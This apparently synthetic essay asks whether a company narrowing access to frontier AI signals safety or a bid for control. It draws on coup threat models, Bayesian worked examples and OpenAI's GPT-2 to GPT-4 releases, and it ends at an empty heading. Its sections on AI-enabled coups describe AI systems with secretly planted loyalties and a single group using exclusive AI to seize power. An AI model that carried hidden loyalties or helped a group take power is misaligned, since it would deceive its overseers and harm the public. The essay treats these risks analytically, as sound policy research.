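# Safety or Control? What Narrowing Access to Frontier AI Can Show

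## Why narrower access to AI is read as a warning sign

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The company that trains it decides who may use it and on what terms, although a government can sometimes overrule that decision. Often the company chooses general release, which lets any paying or registered user work with the model. It can also hold the model back for months, switch off some of its abilities, or admit only a few organisations. These three restrictions are forms of narrowing, meaning that fewer people or organisations can use, study or copy the model than otherwise could.

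Narrower access to AI drew wide attention in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected institutions. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, took the decision as a hint that the supply of AI may split into two tiers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the decision as the best-known case of a growing practice of restricting releases on security grounds.

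People explain decisions to narrow access to frontier AI in two ways. A restriction is safety-led if those who imposed it would have done so to prevent harm, whatever advantage it also brings them. It is control-seeking if they imposed it to keep a capability that others lack and so gain power over them. Some writers treat narrower access as an early sign of control-seeking. Whether that is justified depends partly on what the restriction takes away.

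### What access consists of

In the simplest kind of access, a person sends the model a request and reads the answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access because the user sees none of the model's internal workings.

Using a model without safeguards is a stronger form of access. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. They also keep "helpful-only" versions that do not refuse, which employees use for research and outside testers occasionally get. A tester who gets only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability to help with an attack or the safeguards are preventing it.

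Studying a model requires seeing inside it. Grey-box access shows an evaluator some internal quantities, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access shows everything inside the model and also allows fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how the model behaves. The last level is possession of the weights, the numbers that make the model work. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and keep using it even if the developer later decides to withdraw access. Outsiders can study a model without possessing its weights, because a developer can offer many of the tools they need through a controlled interface.

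Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have reason to be cautious, because evaluators can work out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to mount a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think that measures used in other industries, such as logging and temporary accounts, could deal with most of the risk.

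Three common safety practices each restrict a different part of this access. One is staged release, which widens access in steps, with time between them to watch for harm. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described a sequence in which developers first release the research papers and the broad design, then an interface for querying the model, and the weights only once they understand its safety better. Each step gives up some control for openness, a trade-off that Solaiman set out in work summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Until the last step, most people have less access than a general release would have given them.

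Capability gating leaves the model available but blocks some of its abilities or reserves them for approved users. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a simple version in which users who pass a review reach the model with a dangerous capability through a separate, secured connection, and everybody else gets the model without it. Cruder alternatives block more beneficial uses. Restricting the whole model to a small group also withholds its harmless abilities, and deleting the dangerous knowledge can make the model useless to legitimate researchers.

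Weight security protects a model's weights from theft or unauthorised use. It has little effect on ordinary use, but it prevents nearly everyone from possessing the weights. It also makes the model harder to study, because each additional person with deep access increases the risk of a leak.

### The argument against a single holder

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for treating exclusive access as a danger. The paper, from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, examines how a very small group, perhaps one person, could use AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. It names three risk factors: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems that are secretly loyal to one, and exclusive access to the capabilities that would help someone seize power.

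Suppose AI comes to surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. If everyone had such systems, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because other groups could use theirs to resist. The danger is that one group might have far more capable AI than everyone else. That group could break into automated military systems, or develop weapons without employing anyone who might blow the whistle. It could also weaken constitutional limits with much better political advice than its opponents had.

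Davidson and his co-authors expect the gap to open both between AI projects and within them. They expect high costs to reduce the number of competing projects, and cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Within a project, they expect managers to keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public and from many of their own staff. Once AI can do AI research, the human researchers who now need access will no longer need it. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates, roughly the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Companies already use models internally for months before release. That delay has little effect on the public today, but with such rapid progress it could leave the public a generation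 of AI behind.

They write that chief executives or officials could demand exclusive access "on security or productivity grounds". A head of state could cite national security, and a chief executive could ask for unmonitored use to save time or reduce legal liability. Someone who wanted sole control would therefore give the same reason as someone who feared a leak.

It is unclear how much exclusive access would help a plotter without the other two factors. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson called that route "a lot less clear" than filling an army with machines loyal to one leader, and thought a plotter would most obviously use exclusive access to get such machines installed. He also thought that having two separate companies would already provide much of the protection, since each could check the other's systems for hidden loyalties. If he is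 right, adding a second holder matters more than adding most later ones.

### One holder, several, or everyone

The coup risk of a dangerous capability is highest when only one actor has it, and Forethought's report advises strongly against that arrangement. Denying the capability to everyone is safe only if nobody can get round the guardrails, because the first person who does becomes the only one to have it. Giving it to everyone does the most to prevent exclusive access, but can raise the risk of misuse because terrorists and hostile states get it too. For most capabilities, Davidson and his co-authors regard this added risk as negligible and would make them public. For the dangerous ones, they want several holders, including auditors, government AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, with more than one body monitoring use.

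The recommended level of access depends on the capability. The public should usually have access to strategic planning capabilities. Military capabilities should not spread widely, and several government bodies should oversee them. Employees and auditors should have access to capabilities that automate AI research, so that nobody can build AI with hidden loyalties that others lack the means to detect.

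Hacking ability complicates the reading of narrower access as a warning sign, because the three recommend giving it first only to those who secure critical systems, especially within AI companies and the military, and spreading it more widely afterwards. Defenders need a head start because the same skill can be used to find software flaws to repair or to exploit. Several parties should watch even the defenders' work. In a footnote, the three add that an AI company's early defenders should not include its executives or the staff who do a model's final training, because they are well placed to plant hidden loyalties in the model.

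The best-known argument against exclusive access includes a period of restricted access in its remedy. An outsider who only counted the organisations with access could not tell that remedy from the problem it is meant to solve. The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* shows the same difficulty in a real case. It calls the limits on Mythos "a sensible move by a safety-conscious lab", but objects that one private company was deciding, by its own criteria, who could defend themselves.

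Access can also shrink without anybody setting out to restrict it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western developers merged into a single project to build AI with general, human-level ability. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would probably get less access. It might guard its weights better, because it would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more tempting target. The paper's best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Well-informed people could sincerely support such a merger for security reasons.

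### The objection from good practice

A careful developer limits who can access a dangerous model through staged release, capability gating and weight security. A conscientious company will set tighter limits when the hazard is greater, meaning the harm a model could do if widely available, beyond what existing tools already allow. A company that wanted power would also restrict its most powerful model the most. If both companies had the same model, an outsider may see the same short list of customers, locked-down weights and public explanation. Narrower access therefore cannot by itself indicate control-seeking. In statistical terms, hazard is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the sign and the thing it is meant to indicate, which makes the link between them misleading.

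Suspicion would also fall on the wrong companies, because a careful developer that restricted a dangerous model would look guiltier than a reckless one that put it on general release. If the public or regulators took that judgement seriously, it would push developers towards exactly the releases that safety researchers most want to prevent. Davidson and his co-authors, who raised the concern, also expect plenty of innocent narrowing. They wrote for Forethought that the most powerful capabilities "will probably not be deployed publicly for safety reasons".

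I think that settles less than it may seem to.

The coup argument is about opportunity, and exclusive access creates an opportunity whatever the motives of the people who set it up. Davidson and his co-authors suggest that leaders might only contemplate seizing power once they have a clear chance. If one chief executive restricts access in good faith, the next inherits the restriction intact. The objection refutes a different claim, that outsiders can infer present motives from the restriction.

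The motive for a restriction can also change while the list of permitted users stays the same. In May 2026, Anton Leicht described a second stage after a company restricts access with good intentions, in which the US government notices that the restriction serves the national interest and considers making it a general rule. He pointed out that an intelligence agency that already knows of unpatched software flaws would like to learn which of them a new model can find, so that it can exploit those flaws before they are fixed.

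### Howard's reply to safety by restriction

For Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, centralisation is itself the danger, whatever the motives behind it. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of frontier models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never be used for harm. He concludes that the only way to prevent misuse is to let no one use the model directly and to offer the public a narrow service such as ChatGPT.

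The people who still have the full model, though, can fine-tune it, study and alter its weights, and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead grows. This gives everyone else who cares about money or power a reason to seek access. Some will steal the weights or bribe an insider. Others will train their own model, which Howard estimated in 2023 would cost about $100 million, or seek jobs in the companies and government departments that control access. He expected a society of "haves" and "have-nots". His argument doesn't depend on anyone starting in bad faith, since he predicted that organisations founded to benefit society would end up run by people skilled at chasing profit.

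Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models, arguing that most people would use them to create and protect. Konwinski (2026) takes a similar position in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* and calls for a research commons with access to frontier-scale computing.

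Parts of the 2023 essay now look weak. Howard wrote that "we have time", relying on a forecast that put the chance of transformative, human-level AI by 2043 below 1%. Few would defend that figure after the models of 2026. He also held that nobody can stop model weights from spreading, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that a few will keep them to themselves. His answer is that thieves and rich organisations would get the weights first, leaving law-abiding people behind. The hardest assumption to test is that defenders with open access will keep up with attackers. He granted that if benchtop DNA printers could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing them all would be "a big job", though a smaller one than policing the world's computers.

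The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises a more moderate version of his worry. It allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warns of a precedent that less friendly companies could exploit. It also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by only six to nine months. If Lambert is right, a restriction gives defenders a useful but short head start, and a company that kept one long after open models had caught up would find it harder to justify on safety grounds.

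Besides the narrowing itself, an outsider can observe how long a restriction lasts, whether the restricting body has stated a date or test for ending it, whether that body limits its own use as well as other people's, whether outsiders can review its decisions, and whether any organisation with access is beyond its power to direct or cut off. These are procedural features, meaning facts about how someone makes and runs a restriction. A company bent on control could adopt some of them for appearance's sake. The question for the cases is whether outsiders can use these features to distinguish a safety-led restriction from a control-seeking one, or whether narrower access remains an unreliable sign however closely they look.

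## How safety practice weakens the sign, worked in numbers

Hazard is a confounder here because careful companies restrict their most dangerous models, and those are also the models most worth monopolising. A model that can find unknown flaws in banking software, for example, is worth a great deal to anyone who can keep others from using it. Narrowing and control-seeking will therefore tend to occur together around the most dangerous models, even if neither affects the other.

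An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous models and 1,000 harmless ones, and companies restrict 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Companies that seek control restrict at the same rates as the rest, but they own 8% of the dangerous models and only 2% of the harmless ones, because dangerous models are more valuable to them. Within each group, then, their share is the same for restricted and unrestricted models. An outsider who pools all 2,000 models will find that control-seekers own 7.4% of the restricted models and 2.6% of the unrestricted ones, and may conclude that a restriction makes a control-seeking owner nearly three times as likely. The difference arises only because 90% of the restricted models are dangerous, compared with 10% of the unrestricted ones.

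### Confounding by indication

Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication, where "indication" means the reason for giving a treatment. *Confounding by indication*, an entry in the Catalog of Bias, an online guide to research errors, gives the example of children who took paracetamol and were more likely to develop asthma later. The drug may have had no effect on their asthma risk, since children take paracetamol for fevers and infections, which may themselves be linked to a higher risk.

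The same problem can make a life-saving drug appear to raise the risk of death. In a randomised trial called RALES, the drug spironolactone cut the death rate among patients with severe heart failure by 30%. Freemantle, Marston and colleagues (2013), in *Making inferences on treatment effects from real world data*, tried to reproduce that result from general practitioners' records. They estimated each patient's chance of receiving the drug from factors such as age, other illnesses and other medicines, then paired patients who took it with untreated patients who had the same estimated chance. In the matched sample of 4,412 people, just over 80% of those on the drug survived the first year, almost exactly as in the trial. Yet they appeared to have a substantially higher risk of death than the untreated patients they were paired with.

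Freemantle and colleagues think the prescribing doctors had noticed signs of severe illness that never reached the records. If so, the untreated patients were healthier than the treated patients they were matched with, even when their records looked alike. The comparison was most misleading for patients who seemed unlikely to receive the drug based on their records, because a doctor who prescribes it to someone whose records look fairly good has probably seen something worrying.

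Outsiders judging an AI restriction are in a similar position to the researchers with their records. When a company restricts a model that looks harmless from outside, it may be hoarding the model, or its staff may have seen test results that nobody else has. The company usually knows the hazard better than anyone else, and its account is hard to check because external evaluators often get only brief, shallow access.

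Researchers have partial remedies, two of which also apply to AI. One is to analyse each reason for treatment separately. Catalog of Bias describes how Brusselaers and colleagues did this for proton pump inhibitors, drugs that reduce stomach acid, after finding more oesophageal cancer among people who took them. They grouped patients by whether the condition being treated raises the risk of that cancer, lowers it or has no known link with it. The excess of cancer persisted in all three groups, which suggested that the drug was a cause. An equivalent check on an AI company would compare how tightly it restricts more and less dangerous models. Safety is enough to explain the restrictions if they cover only the dangerous models, but if the company restricts harmless models just as tightly, it must have some other reason.

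The other remedy is to compare two treatments for the same illness, so that everyone in the comparison was ill enough to need treatment. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* (2026), a guide for junior researchers, lists this among the ways to reduce confounding by indication. For example, *Initiation of eplerenone vs. spironolactone and all-cause mortality in HFrEF* (2026) compared two heart-failure drugs and found a 17% lower risk of death with eplerenone. The equivalent for AI is to compare how two companies each restricted a dangerous model.

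### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often companies restrict models for either reason.

Suppose an outsider initially sees a 5% chance that a company is seeking control. A company with a dangerous new model will restrict access with probability 0.90 if it acts on safety grounds and 0.95 if it seeks control. Among 2,000 companies with such a model, 100 seek control, and 95 of those restrict access. Of the other 1,900, 1,710 also restrict access. Control-seekers are therefore 95 of the 1,805 companies that restrict access, so seeing a restriction raises the outsider's estimate only from 5% to about 5.3%.

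Now suppose the model is harmless. A company acting on safety grounds restricts it with a probability of only 0.10, perhaps from excess caution, while a control-seeker does so with a probability of 0.60. Then 60 control-seekers and 190 others restrict access, so the estimated probability that a company restricting access is a control-seeker rises to 24%.

The likelihood ratio expresses the difference in one number. It is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. For the harmless model it is 0.60 divided by 0.10, which is 6. For the dangerous model it is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, and a ratio of exactly 1 would mean that the observation had no value as evidence. To update an estimate, the outsider turns it into odds and multiplies:

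odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

An estimate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 19, which is 24%.

| Model | Chance of restriction if safety-led | Chance of restriction if control-seeking | Likelihood ratio | Estimate of control-seeking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 5.3% |
| Harmless | 10% | 60% | 6 | 24% |
| Equally likely to be either | 50% | 77.5% | 1.55 | 7.5% |

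The last row describes an outsider who has no idea how dangerous the model is. The restriction raises this outsider's estimate of control-seeking only from 5% to 7.5%, but it raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 88%. The outsider should therefore conclude mostly that the company has built something dangerous. Narrowing access is informative about motive only when the outsider knows that the hazard is low.

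The result for the dangerous model hardly depends on how often control-seekers are assumed to restrict it. Even if they did so every time, the ratio would be 1 divided by 0.90, and the estimate would reach only 5.5%. The more reliably careful companies restrict dangerous models, the lower this ceiling becomes, because a restriction does less to distinguish control-seekers from them. The starting estimate matters more. Someone who began at 20% would end at 21% for the dangerous model and 60% for the harmless one. There may also be reason to start higher for a dangerous model, since it is more worth controlling, but that reason comes from the danger and would apply equally before any restriction.

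If the company instead put the dangerous model on general release, even if doing so were reckless, the estimate would fall to about 2.6%, because companies seeking control rarely make such a model widely available.

The 24% estimate for harmless models is less certain than it looks because it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the outsider has judged the hazard correctly. If one in ten of the models that look harmless is dangerous, as with the patients who were sicker than their records showed, the estimate drops to about 16%. The second is that companies restrict access only for safety or control. Companies also ration models because they are short of computing power, or sell them only to large customers because that pays better. If such reasons led 30% of companies with no interest in control to restrict a harmless model, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 2, and the estimate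 would fall to under 10%.

### Seven features to look for

When a model is dangerous, an outsider has to examine the details of the restriction, not just the fact that it exists. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter Richards Heuer wrote for the CIA's intelligence analysts, describes how to choose which details deserve attention. Heuer tells analysts to take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits every explanation, because they tend to settle on a favourite and collect whatever fits it. A high temperature, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it gives a doctor little help in identifying the illness because so many illnesses cause one.

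A company's own account of its motives has the same weakness, because a careful company and a control-seeking one would both cite security. Heuer shows the problem with a made-up exercise on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements have no value as evidence there, because he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are useful evidence, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate. An outsider judging a company likewise needs facts that are more probable under one explanation than the other.

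Of the seven candidates, the first six are procedural features. The seventh is strictly structural, since it concerns who holds the capability, not how anyone makes decisions about it.

**Scope that fits the hazard** means that a restriction covers the dangerous abilities, the people likely to misuse them, and little else. A company worried about hacking has reason not to withhold translation or medical research as well, because doing so loses it money and goodwill. A company that wants an advantage over everyone gains from withholding them too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, proposes that access become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for serious harm increase. It treats both locking down low-risk systems and giving unrestricted access to every gain in capability as mistakes. It also widens access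 within a tier once a system has passed the relevant safety tests, so an outsider could check whether a restriction loosens when the evidence improves. A poor fit can be innocent, because developers may not know how to block one ability without damaging others.

**Disclosure to those affected** means telling the people whose access is limited that a limit exists and roughly what it covers. Safety rarely requires hiding the limit from them, but a company seeking control may want competitors to keep using a weakened tool without noticing. A company can admit that a filter exists while keeping its details secret so that attackers can't use them to get around it.

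**An exit condition** is a stated date or test at which a restriction ends or must be justified again. A developer who fears a particular harm has a natural point to stop, such as when defenders have fixed the vulnerable software or when rival models with the same ability are freely available. Someone who profits from exclusivity has no such point and would prefer to leave the restriction open-ended. Honest developers may not be able to predict when the danger will pass, but they can still set a date to review the restriction, so a missing review date is harder to excuse than a missing end date.

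**Published criteria** are the rules the restricting body uses to decide who gets access and for what purpose. They let a hospital that was turned away compare itself with a bank that was admitted. A control-seeker would want to favour allies and refuse rivals, and published rules make such favouritism visible. Toh and Jain want a standards body to publish the criteria for each tier, the evidence a system needs and the conditions attached to access, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the protocols computers use to communicate. Part of the complaint about Mythos in *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* was that no agreed framework for such criteria existed, so the lack of published criteria could reflect a young industry as much as a bad motive.

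**Outside review** means that someone the restricting body does not control can examine its decisions and report on or overturn them. The reviewer might find that the claimed hazard does not exist, or that the company refused a competitor for no good reason. Only a company with something to hide has much to fear from such findings. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* compares three arrangements. Developers can classify their own systems quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators can set legal thresholds, which carry authority but are slow and coarse. The third, which Toh and Jain prefer, is an independent body that certifies the classification against published tests. A company may lack outside review for innocent reasons, such as the risk of leaks or a secrecy law that forbids it.

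**Self-application** means that the restricting body limits its own use of the capability as well as other people's. Its presence is stronger evidence of a safety motive than its absence is of a control motive. A company can honestly believe that a hacking model is dangerous to the public but safe with its own engineers, so many safety-led restrictions will lack self-application. Control-seeking restrictions will almost never have it, because their purpose is to let the restricting body use the capability while others cannot. Suppose that 70% of safety-led restrictions lack it and 98% of control-seeking ones do. Its absence is then only 1.4 times as probable under control-seeking as under safety, while its presence is 15 times as probable under safety (30% against 2%).

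**Several independent holders** are organisations that have access and that the restricting body cannot direct or easily cut off. Government laboratories with their own copy might qualify, as might a rival company with an equally capable model. A customer who uses the model through the company's own servers does not qualify, however large, if the company can close the account. Anyone who wanted exclusive control would avoid creating independent holders, so their presence is some evidence of good motives. That evidence is weaker when the holders exist because of competition, since the company may have done nothing to create them and may regret that they exist, but they still make exclusive control harder. Their absence can also be innocent, since keeping few copies helps secure the weights.

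### Adding the features together

For the dangerous model, the odds after the restriction that the company is seeking control are 1 to 18, a probability of 5.3%. Suppose an outsider then finds no exit condition, no published criteria and no outside review. Suppose also that each absence has a likelihood ratio of 2, as it would if, for example, 40% of safety-led restrictions and 80% of control-seeking ones lacked the feature.

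How much the same three absences raise the outsider's estimate depends on how correlated they are. If they are independent, the outsider can multiply their ratios (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), so the odds become 8 to 18 and the estimate rises to about 31%. If they are fully correlated, so that a restriction lacking one always lacks the others, the second and third add nothing. The ratio stays at 2 and the estimate reaches only 10%.

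Forensic scientists face this choice whenever they combine test results. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories should report their checks on honey, notes that three findings with a ratio of 5 each can be multiplied to give 125 only if no finding influences the others. When two findings are probably strongly correlated, a cautious analyst counts only one.

The calculation requires missing criteria and missing review to be independent within each explanation. Among all restrictions, the two will often go together because control-seekers tend to omit both, and that does not harm the calculation. It is a problem if they also go together among safety-led restrictions. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the medical version, in which the second test catches a larger share of the infected people the first test had caught than of those it had missed, and so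 mostly repeats the first.

A single innocent cause could produce all three absences that alarm an outsider. A company that rushes out an AI restriction in a week may not have had time to write criteria, arrange a review or agree on an end date. A government secrecy order could prevent all three. For most restrictions, the absences are probably neither fully independent nor fully correlated. If the second and third absences each had a ratio of 1.5 once the outsider knew about the first, the estimate would be 20%.

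The calculation also has to include the features that are present. On the figures above, 60% of safety-led restrictions and 20% of control-seeking ones have a given feature, so finding it divides the odds of control-seeking by three. If an outsider had reached an estimate of 31% and then learned that the company had told its users about the limits, the estimate would fall to about 13%, provided disclosure followed the same pattern and was independent of the other features. A critic who lists only the missing features can make almost any restriction look sinister. Heuer also gives the opposite warning, that analysts should consider what they would expect to see but don't, because the steps an adversary has failed to take may matter more than the visible ones.

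### Three meanings of irreducible noise

Someone who calls narrower access an irreducibly noisy sign might mean that there are too few cases to learn from, that people seeking control can fake the features, or that the motives are too mixed for either label to be true. More evidence helps with only some of these problems.

The shortage of cases affects every likelihood ratio above. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (2024) shows that repeated weak tests can add up to a firm diagnosis of a disease so rare that a single positive result means almost nothing. But the results must be independent given the patient's true condition, and researchers can check that only if a separate, reliable test has established who is ill. No such test exists for AI restrictions, since companies do not admit to seeking control. Even a few confirmed cases would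 not help much. If outsiders confirmed five control-seeking restrictions and found that four lacked outside review, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. That range is too wide to show whether missing review is evidence of control-seeking at all. The uncertainty would shrink as cases accumulated, or if restrictions in another field, with known outcomes, turned out to be a fair guide.

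Studying more cases does not solve the problem of imitation. Once outsiders rely on published criteria, a company seeking control can publish some too, and a ratio that held in older cases then drifts towards 1. Heuer suggests that analysts note how easily someone could fake each piece of evidence and who would have a reason to. He also warns them not to dismiss deception because they have found no trace of it, since a well-planned deception would leave few. A partial remedy is to give most weight to features that a company seeking control could not copy without giving up some of that control.

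Mixed motives are a harder problem, because there may be no fact of the matter for better evidence to uncover. The 5% and the 31% are both probabilities that a company is seeking control, and they make sense only if it either is or isn't. Suppose a board's fear of attacks and its desire for an advantage would each have been enough to make it restrict a model. The restriction is then safety-led by definition, because the board would have imposed it without the desire for an advantage, but that desire was also real and sufficient. If the board needed both reasons, the restriction isn't safety-led, but calling it control-seeking would leave out the fear of attacks, which was also necessary. Board members may also vote the same way for different reasons.

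It can help to consider the decision to impose such a restriction separately from the decision to extend it. A company might first withhold a model because of a real danger, then withhold it for a second year because rivals still have nothing like it. The restriction as a whole then has no single motive, but the decision to extend it may have one.

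## OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-4: a staged release and what followed

OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, has restricted access to its models since 2019, long enough for outsiders to compare its promises with its actions. It lifted its first restriction, on the language model GPT-2, after nine months, but set no end date for its restrictions on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could write a coherent page of prose, though it sometimes described fires burning under water and needed several tries to produce a good sample. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fake social media posts, and produce spam and phishing. In February 2019 the company therefore published a paper and a much smaller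 version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly in six months.

That was only a promise to review the restriction. The staged release came in May, when OpenAI published a larger version of the model and shared the two largest versions with selected partners. The table gives each model's size in parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

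| 2019 | Largest version released | Released or shared alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; larger versions for partners |
| August | 774 million | Early partner results; a model legal agreement for sharing |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Code and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

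OpenAI said it released the 355-million-parameter version in May because that version carried much less risk than the full model and many others could already build something similar. It said the factors it weighed included how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would replicate the work, and any signs of real misuse.

Four research organisations studied the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University tested whether people believed the models' text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists could use them. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or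 a partner's findings could change the plan.

The findings were mixed. In one Cornell group, 72% of people judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at Middlebury showed that fine-tuned versions could write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But Cornell's credibility score rose only from 6.72 out of 10 for the 774-million-parameter version to 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. It released the full model in November.

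### How much the ending proves

OpenAI held its review on time and released GPT-2 roughly when it had said it would, although it could have cited the propaganda or the imperfect detector as a reason to withhold the model for another year. This fits well with a restriction motivated by safety.

By November, however, even a company that wanted exclusive control would have lost little by releasing the model. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, and other developers had released larger language models since August.

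The end of a restriction is most informative when the company still has something to lose by ending it, as some invented figures show. In the earlier illustration, an outsider who could not tell how dangerous GPT-2 was would have put the chance of control-seeking at 7.5% after seeing the restriction. Suppose that 60% of safety-led restrictions end on schedule, and that 30% of control-seeking ones do too once rivals have caught up. Seeing the restriction end on schedule then lowers the estimate to 3.9%. If rivals had still been far behind, perhaps only 5% of control-seeking restrictions would have ended on schedule, and the estimate would have fallen to 0.7%.

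The rivals' models also weaken the safety case for the final months, because withholding GPT-2 prevented little once people could download a larger model. OpenAI said it kept to the schedule to give other developers a complete test case. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and would have to create them if none existed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had staged the release of a similar model, Grover.

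Such schedules depend on keeping the weights secure until release. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The partners provided some outside review, though OpenAI chose them and kept the final decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors under such an arrangement may fear losing early access if they share unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets it. That fear does not seem to have stopped GPT-2's reviewers from sharing such results, since Middlebury's findings on propaganda were unflattering.

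### GPT-3: a service and an exclusive licence

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Customers could use it only through an API, an interface that let their software send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and get text back, so they never had its weights.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the model openly. Selling access would help pay for its research. The model was so large that few organisations could afford to run it themselves. The company could also cut off anyone who misused a service, but it could not take back released weights. It began with a private beta, reviewed every application before launch, and published the questions it asked, such as who the end users were and how open-ended the product was. A separate programme for academics admitted very few researchers, although tens of thousands had applied.

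Later events gave the third reason some support. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that was studying open weights, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done so if the hackers had held the weights. But an API served both revenue and safety, so we cannot tell from OpenAI's choice of one which mattered more.

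The next step is harder to explain by safety. In September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3" for use in its own products. In its own announcement the same day, OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusive" and assured developers that their access through the API would continue. Neither company gave a safety reason, though OpenAI could have argued that fewer copies are easier to guard. Fear of misuse can explain why OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, but not why Microsoft could license the model when its competitors could not. The commercial explanation is simpler, since Microsoft had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained the model.

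### GPT-4: open for business, closed to study

By March 2023 almost anyone willing to pay could use OpenAI's best model, GPT-4, which the company sold to ChatGPT subscribers at launch and to businesses through the API. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as grounds for leaving out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power behind it, and how the company had assembled the training data. OpenAI planned to give more detail to outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness, but it did not name the parties or give a date.

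The wording gives both reasons equal weight, but Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, did not. He told Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* (2023) at the launch that the secrecy was primarily about competition, and that safety would become a reason as models grew more capable. In an interview with The Verge that week, quoted in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023), he likewise called safety "not yet as salient a reason" and said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." Mollman adds legal liability as a possible third motive, because artists were already suing other AI companies over their training data.

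Sutskever's remarks deserve more weight than most statements of motive, because a company that wants to look responsible will stress safety, and an executive who ranks it second is probably being candid. On his account, the secrecy around GPT-4 was mainly commercial, and OpenAI would probably have withheld most of the same details even without any fear of harm. That does not make the secrecy control-seeking in the sense that worries writers on coups, since firms routinely guard trade secrets from rivals and OpenAI was selling the capability itself to the public.

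### The seven features at each step

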